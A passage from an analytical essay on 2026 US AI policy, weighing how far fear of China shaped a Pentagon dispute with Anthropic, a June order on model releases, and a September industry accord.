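The Pentagon dispute began over contract terms. Military officials dislike suppliers that restrict how they use a product, and they would probably have objected to Anthropic's limits even if Amodei had never written about China.

The immediate cause of the June order was Amazon's report about a model that was very good at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had already described this ability as the reason for the White House's new interest in controlling AI. The race argument was mostly used against such controls. Trump had used it in May to delay the executive order, and Sacks used it in late June to oppose restricting releases. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks recalled Trump's view that being "pro-innovation"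 was the way to win the global race, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Lutnick, however, cited China as a reason to withhold the models. Fear of China can't by itself explain what officials decided, since they could use it to argue for either releasing a model or blocking it.

The framing may still have had an indirect effect. For two years the labs had told Washington that their models were strategic assets, and an official who believes that may turn to export controls sooner than to consumer protection law. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. But Mythos's hacking ability could have led officials to the same view without lab leaders' essays.

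The June order was also an odd success for securitization. The labs had talked a lot about threats, but Lutnick imposed an exceptional measure on one of them without asking Congress.

Basu linked the September accord to the run of safety incidents that preceded it rather than to any new fear of China. The argument that America had to stay ahead may have done more to keep the accord mild than to bring it about, because Trump didn't want to "stifle" an industry whose dominance he saw as part of his legacy.
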